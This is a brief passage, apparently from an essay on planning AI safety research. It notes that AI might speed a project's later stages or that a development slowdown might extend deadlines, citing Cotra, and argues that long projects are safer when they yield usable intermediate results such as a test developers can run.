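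AI may also help a slow project finish in time by speeding up its later stages, so that work planned for eight years takes four or five. Governments or companies may also slow AI development, which would move the deadline back. According to Cotra, a number of researchers and industry leaders now advocate this. Neither the faster research nor the slowdown is certain enough to plan on. A long project is much safer if it produces something usable along the way, such as a test that developers can run after the first year, than if everything depends on a result in the eighth.
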